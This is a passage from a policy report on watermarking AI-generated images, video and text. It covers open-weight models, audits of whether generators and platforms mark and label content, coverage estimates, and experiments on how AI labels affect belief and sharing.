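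Makers of popular interfaces, the programs that let people run a model without writing code, could add a watermark to every finished picture. Stable Diffusion's reference code used the same design, and if an interface is open source, anyone could publish a copy that doesn't add the watermark. But many people never change a program's defaults, so many of the pictures casual users make would still be marked. Fine-tuning the model also wouldn't remove the watermark, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

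Cloud providers can mark all the output of a ready-to-use open model they offer, because they run it as a hosted service. But when they rent out a bare machine, they would have to inspect their customers' work to know that it was generating pictures. Inspection would seriously intrude on everyone else who rents a machine, and it would not affect offenders who already avoid the cloud.

### Marking as a condition of release

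In the most direct proposal, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argue that before releasing a general-purpose generative model for public use, its developer should have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect the model's output. The developer would also have to give the public a tool for checking whether the model had produced a particular item. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper.

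The case for this is that it puts the duty on the party best able to meet it, at the last moment when a law can still affect every copy. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* also argues that the requirement is technically feasible. That has largely proved true for hosted services since 2023, as large providers now mark their output and some offer public detectors.

Whether a marking requirement is feasible for open-weight models depends on whether the regulator tests them before or after fine-tuning. OpenStamp would pass at release, with more than 99% detection in its designers' experiments, but a modest amount of fine-tuning could make the mark undetectable in most short texts. A law that required marks to survive fine-tuning would currently amount to a ban on releasing open language models, because none of the marks tested here reliably does. Developers could comply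 with a law that tested only the original and quantised versions, and it would cover people who use a model with little or no modification. The EU considered asking for marks in open weights but decided only to encourage them.

The public detection tool would also be hard to provide. Bakshi and colleagues' detector has to run the model on every text it checks, and the developer has to operate it because the original weights are secret. A university group that published a model would have to keep the detector running for years. The detector's score also varies with the kind of unmarked text, so the developer cannot promise one false positive rate for all writers. A group that publishes every stage of its training so that others can study or repeat it would have to start withholding the unmarked version of its model.

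Adding the mark takes little computation by comparison. Scharff and colleagues marked a model with eight billion parameters in about four hours on four professional graphics cards, or six hours on eight cards for the version that better withstands merging. Marking slightly reduced the model's quality. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 85.0% to 82.5% with the standard mark and 81.9% with the more merge-resistant one. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by just over one percentage point.

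Developers of open models have a fair complaint about competition. A hosted service can use SynthID-Text, which preserves the model's word probabilities on average, but the marks that open models learn most easily distort the text more. A legal duty to mark text would therefore make open models slightly worse and barely affect hosted ones. It would also put developers who comply at a disadvantage to those who publish unmarked weights from countries without the rule. Exempting small developers would ease their burden, but it would also keep new unmarked models legally available to anyone.

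## Audits of whether marks reach readers

A mark helps a reader only if the generator adds it, it is still there when someone posts the file, and the platform turns it into a label that people notice. Since 2025, researchers and journalists have tested these steps, mainly by making pictures and videos with popular services and posting them.

### Marks at the source

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025), more than a year before the EU's rule took effect. They chose the systems from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, and asked each for at least two pictures, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files, any public code and the companies' documentation for metadata or an invisible watermark. Nineteen systems (38%) had a machine-readable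 mark, though five of those marked only some of their pictures.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with nine of the 30 apps and websites built on someone else's model and two of the ten systems on Hugging Face. Stability AI's own website added a watermark, for example, but its SDXL model produced unmarked pictures on Hugging Face. Twelve of the 19 systems that marked their pictures used metadata, which a screenshot removes. Only nine systems put a visible label on the fake photograph, and five of those let users remove it.

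The 38% may be slightly too low, because the researchers had software to read only two kinds of invisible watermark. A company that used another kind without mentioning it would have counted as unmarked.

Well-known services now do much better. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 photorealistic pictures and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU and Californian rules took effect. Fifteen of the files (88%) contained a machine-readable mark that free tools could detect. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. The result doesn't show what the law achieved, because the sample left out the small apps that did worst in 2025, and several of the large companies already marked their output then.

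The laws also require a way to check for marks. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, describes an August 2026 test of 13 companies, done with the human-rights group WITNESS. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every picture from its own generator. Indicator thought the seven seemed to be breaking the law. This is uncertain because the EU had given existing systems until December, and California has since allowed providers to send people to a third-party tool.

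Ordinary editing caused some of the failures that other testers found. In a Reuters test in July, Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping, according to an overview by the association of European public broadcasters (EBU, 2026). EBU's staff also saw Google's detector miss a Google picture that someone had photographed on a screen, although the EU Code expects marks to survive this.

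Nobody has comparable figures for text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that OpenAI's watermarking mainly covers images and audio. Anthropic marks text but restricts access to the detector. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require a shared test or an independent audit, so outsiders may never be able to calculate what share of AI-written text carries a mark.

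All these tests took place before 2 December 2026, when the EU's grace period for older systems ended. National authorities are only starting to enforce the rule. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that Poland opened the EU's first fully formed national AI enforcement office on 28 October. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix or withdraw systems, and fine them. But the EU has not finished its common technical standards for marking and detection.

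### From the mark to a label

Social platforms can read a mark and show a label, and several promised in 2024 to do so. In October 2025 Indicator published the first large test of those promises. Over three weeks, its reporters made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

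The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested how eight platforms handled one video made with OpenAI's Sora. The reporters confirmed that the file contained signed metadata naming OpenAI, then posted it with the default settings. All eight platforms stripped the metadata. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to open.

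| Test | Date | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% labelled |
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | Labelled on one, metadata kept on none |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 pictures and videos, on five platforms | From 14% labelled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 61% labelled: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

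Indicator repeated its test with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. Results depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload the file. Some failures began before upload, since Meta did not seem to add signed metadata to pictures from its own AI website, although it helps run the group that sets the standard. Labelling could work well when the marks were good. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from IPTC, the news industry's standards body, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything the testers had made with OpenAI's models.

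Instagram labelled 14% of files in March and 82% in September, though the second test used different tools. The September sample included five files from the same three companies as in March, and Instagram labelled all five, which would have been extremely unlikely if it were still missing six files out of seven. YouTube was less consistent. It labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video that the researchers uploaded in September. One file isn't enough to tell whether YouTube had got worse or the video was unusual.

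X does not disclose how it detects AI content. It labelled seven of the 17 files in September, and all seven came either from its own generator, Grok, or from tools that use Google's SynthID watermark. It did not label files from Adobe and CapCut that had valid signed metadata. This suggests that X may be reading the watermark rather than the metadata, though 17 files are too few to be sure.

When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files from their own companies. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to files it had labelled. A video that spreads from one platform to another may therefore arrive with a watermark or no mark at all.

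### Fakes that people actually post

Upload tests measure how platforms handle files from tools that mark their output, posted by people who want the label to appear. Someone trying to deceive viewers will use a tool that adds no mark or remove the mark before posting, so these tests leave out the content that mandates are most meant to expose.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. Most came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and the rest from searches for AI-related words. The researchers examined a random 500 by eye. In the 400 posts from the first group of searches, they found 43 deepfakes, meaning synthetic images or videos realistic enough to be mistaken for genuine ones. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had one of the platforms' AI labels. With so few cases, the true labelling rate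 for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

Even this method misses the best fakes. The researchers classed a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it, so they would have counted a flawless deepfake as real. They know this can happen because five posts they had classed as genuine or unclear had an AI label. If people who make flawless fakes also remove the marks, the true share of labelled deepfakes is lower than 33%. The researchers also could not count fakes that a platform had deleted before the search, which would make the platforms look worse than they are.

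Earlier field studies found that labels depended heavily on honest users. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics of TikTok accounts that posted AI content automatically. The accounts' owners had labelled 30% of the posts, and TikTok had labelled 1%. In the 2026 sample, users had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, so the platforms now add a larger share than before.

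A label may also be hard to see. TikTok and X put all their labels where viewers see them immediately, but Instagram hid 40% of its labels in the post's description and YouTube hid 18%.

### Enforcement in China

China's rules have been in force the longest, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers, states that the Cyberspace Administration of China warned three of ByteDance's AI services on 28 April 2026 and ordered them to fix missing labels. If this is right, one of the country's largest technology companies was still omitting some labels nearly eight months after the rules took effect. The warning does not show how much Chinese AI content carries a mark.

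In the 2025 generator audit, six of the 50 systems came from companies listed in mainland China, and none of the six added a machine-readable mark. By September 2026, files from ByteDance's CapCut and from Kling, another Chinese video generator, contained both metadata and a visible watermark. Both come from bigger companies than the six, and the researchers tested versions available in Europe, so the contrast does not show that Chinese law caused the change. Retesting the original six would take little work and would show whether smaller companies have also started marking their files.

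### How much synthetic content ends up with a label

The audits make it possible to estimate how much synthetic content ends up with a label. The estimate multiplies the share that survives each step:

coverage = (1 − u) × m × s × p

Here u is the share of synthetic items that come from unmarked open-weight models, m is the share of the remaining items that their generators mark, s is the share of those marks that survive until upload, and p is the share of marked uploads that platforms label.

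The September 2026 tests supply two of these figures. Generators put machine-readable marks on 15 of the 17 files, so m is 88%. The researchers made 52 uploads of the marked files, and platforms labelled 34 of them, so p is 65%. Nobody has measured s in everyday use. The researchers uploaded files straight from the generator, but ordinary users take screenshots, edit pictures and copy them from other platforms. If 80% of marks survived this and no content came from unmarked open models, coverage would be 0.88 × 0.80 × 0.65, or about 46%.

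The table shows how the figure falls as open models produce more of the content. The second column uses the September tests. The third column replaces 88% with 43%, the rate in the 2025 generator audit when its Hugging Face systems are excluded. The last column assumes that every hosted service marks its output and that platforms label every marked file. All three columns assume that 80% of marks survive.

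| Share from unmarked open models | Popular tools, 2026 | Wider range of services, 2025 | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 22% | 80% |
| 20% | 37% | 18% | 64% |
| 50% | 23% | 11% | 40% |
| 80% | 9% | 4% | 16% |

The best way to raise coverage depends on what share of content comes from unmarked open models, which nobody knows. If the share is 20%, full compliance by hosted services and platforms would raise coverage from 37% to 64%, while eliminating unmarked open models would raise it only to 46%. If the share is 80%, full compliance would raise coverage only from 9% to 16%.

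That share also varies with the purpose. It is probably low for holiday cards and advertisements, but it is close to 100% for the offenders whom the Internet Watch Foundation monitors, who avoid hosted services altogether. If someone uses a hosted service but runs a good removal attack, s is close to zero and so is coverage, however well everyone else complies.

The formula leaves out labels that do not depend on a mark. Users declare some of their own content, and platforms labelled two of the seven uploads of Luma's files, which had no machine-readable mark. Real coverage should therefore be somewhat higher than the table's figures. The 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found among deepfakes falls within the table's range, but this does not confirm the assumptions, because many combinations of them would give the same figure.

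### Whether labels change what people believe

A label that appears may still have little effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated picture, either with one of several labels or without one. On average, the labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The typical person who saw a label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 40th to 42nd percentile of belief among those who saw no label.

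In the first experiment, a label that said only "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for one that said "Manipulated". The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post, whereas the labels that did not mention AI made sharing less likely. Provenance mandates mostly require plain AI labels, since a generator can record that it made a picture but not whether someone will use it to deceive people.

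Those experiments used only misleading pictures, so they could not show how labels affect accurate content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each person judged 24 posts, half of them true and half false, with AI-generated pictures on half of each. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw some labels on the wrong pictures.

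Labels slightly helped people judge false claims illustrated with AI pictures. They judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the picture.

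Studies of text have found similar results. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted labelled headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole article. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults, but had only limited wider effects.

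Other experiments found that labels had no effect on some outcomes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes a test with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy changed readers' views just as much when they were labeled as written by AI as when they were labeled as written by a human expert. Most of the readers believed the labels. This is consistent with the studies of fake pictures, because an argument about whether colleges should pay student athletes can be equally good whoever wrote it, while a picture of a flooded hospital is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph.

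Results on sharing are also mixed. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* found no significant overall effect, matching the result for the plain label in Wittenberg and colleagues' study. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, found that labels made people less willing to share political posts, including true ones. All these studies asked people what they would do and did not observe actual sharing.

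People do not necessarily remember a label, either. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI picture, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the publisher's newsletter hardly changed, and many participants could not correctly recall where the picture came from.

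### Unlabelled fakes that seem more real

If people expect AI content to have a label, they may take a picture without one to be genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or altered pictures. For two of the three groups, the researchers labelled only three of the six AI pictures.

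Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also increased the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures, by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found an increase, in a much larger sample.

*It Works When It Works*, by contrast, found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled AI pictures in its second experiment. The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: the missing label made a picture seem more authentic, but seeing labels on other pictures made people more suspicious of everything. Which effect is stronger may depend on the mix of pictures people see and how often they have seen such labels before.

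The German figures suggest that if platforms label a third of fakes, the average fake becomes about 0.05 standard deviations less believable, because the loss for labelled fakes outweighs the gain for the rest. If platforms label only a sixth, the two effects roughly cancel. Below that, the average fake becomes slightly more believable than it would be without labels. These estimates probably overstate the danger at low coverage, because people who rarely see a label have little reason to draw conclusions from its absence. But even when labels make the average fake less believable, they can help someone who makes fakes with an unmarked model, because those fakes never get the label and benefit from any extra trust in unlabelled pictures.
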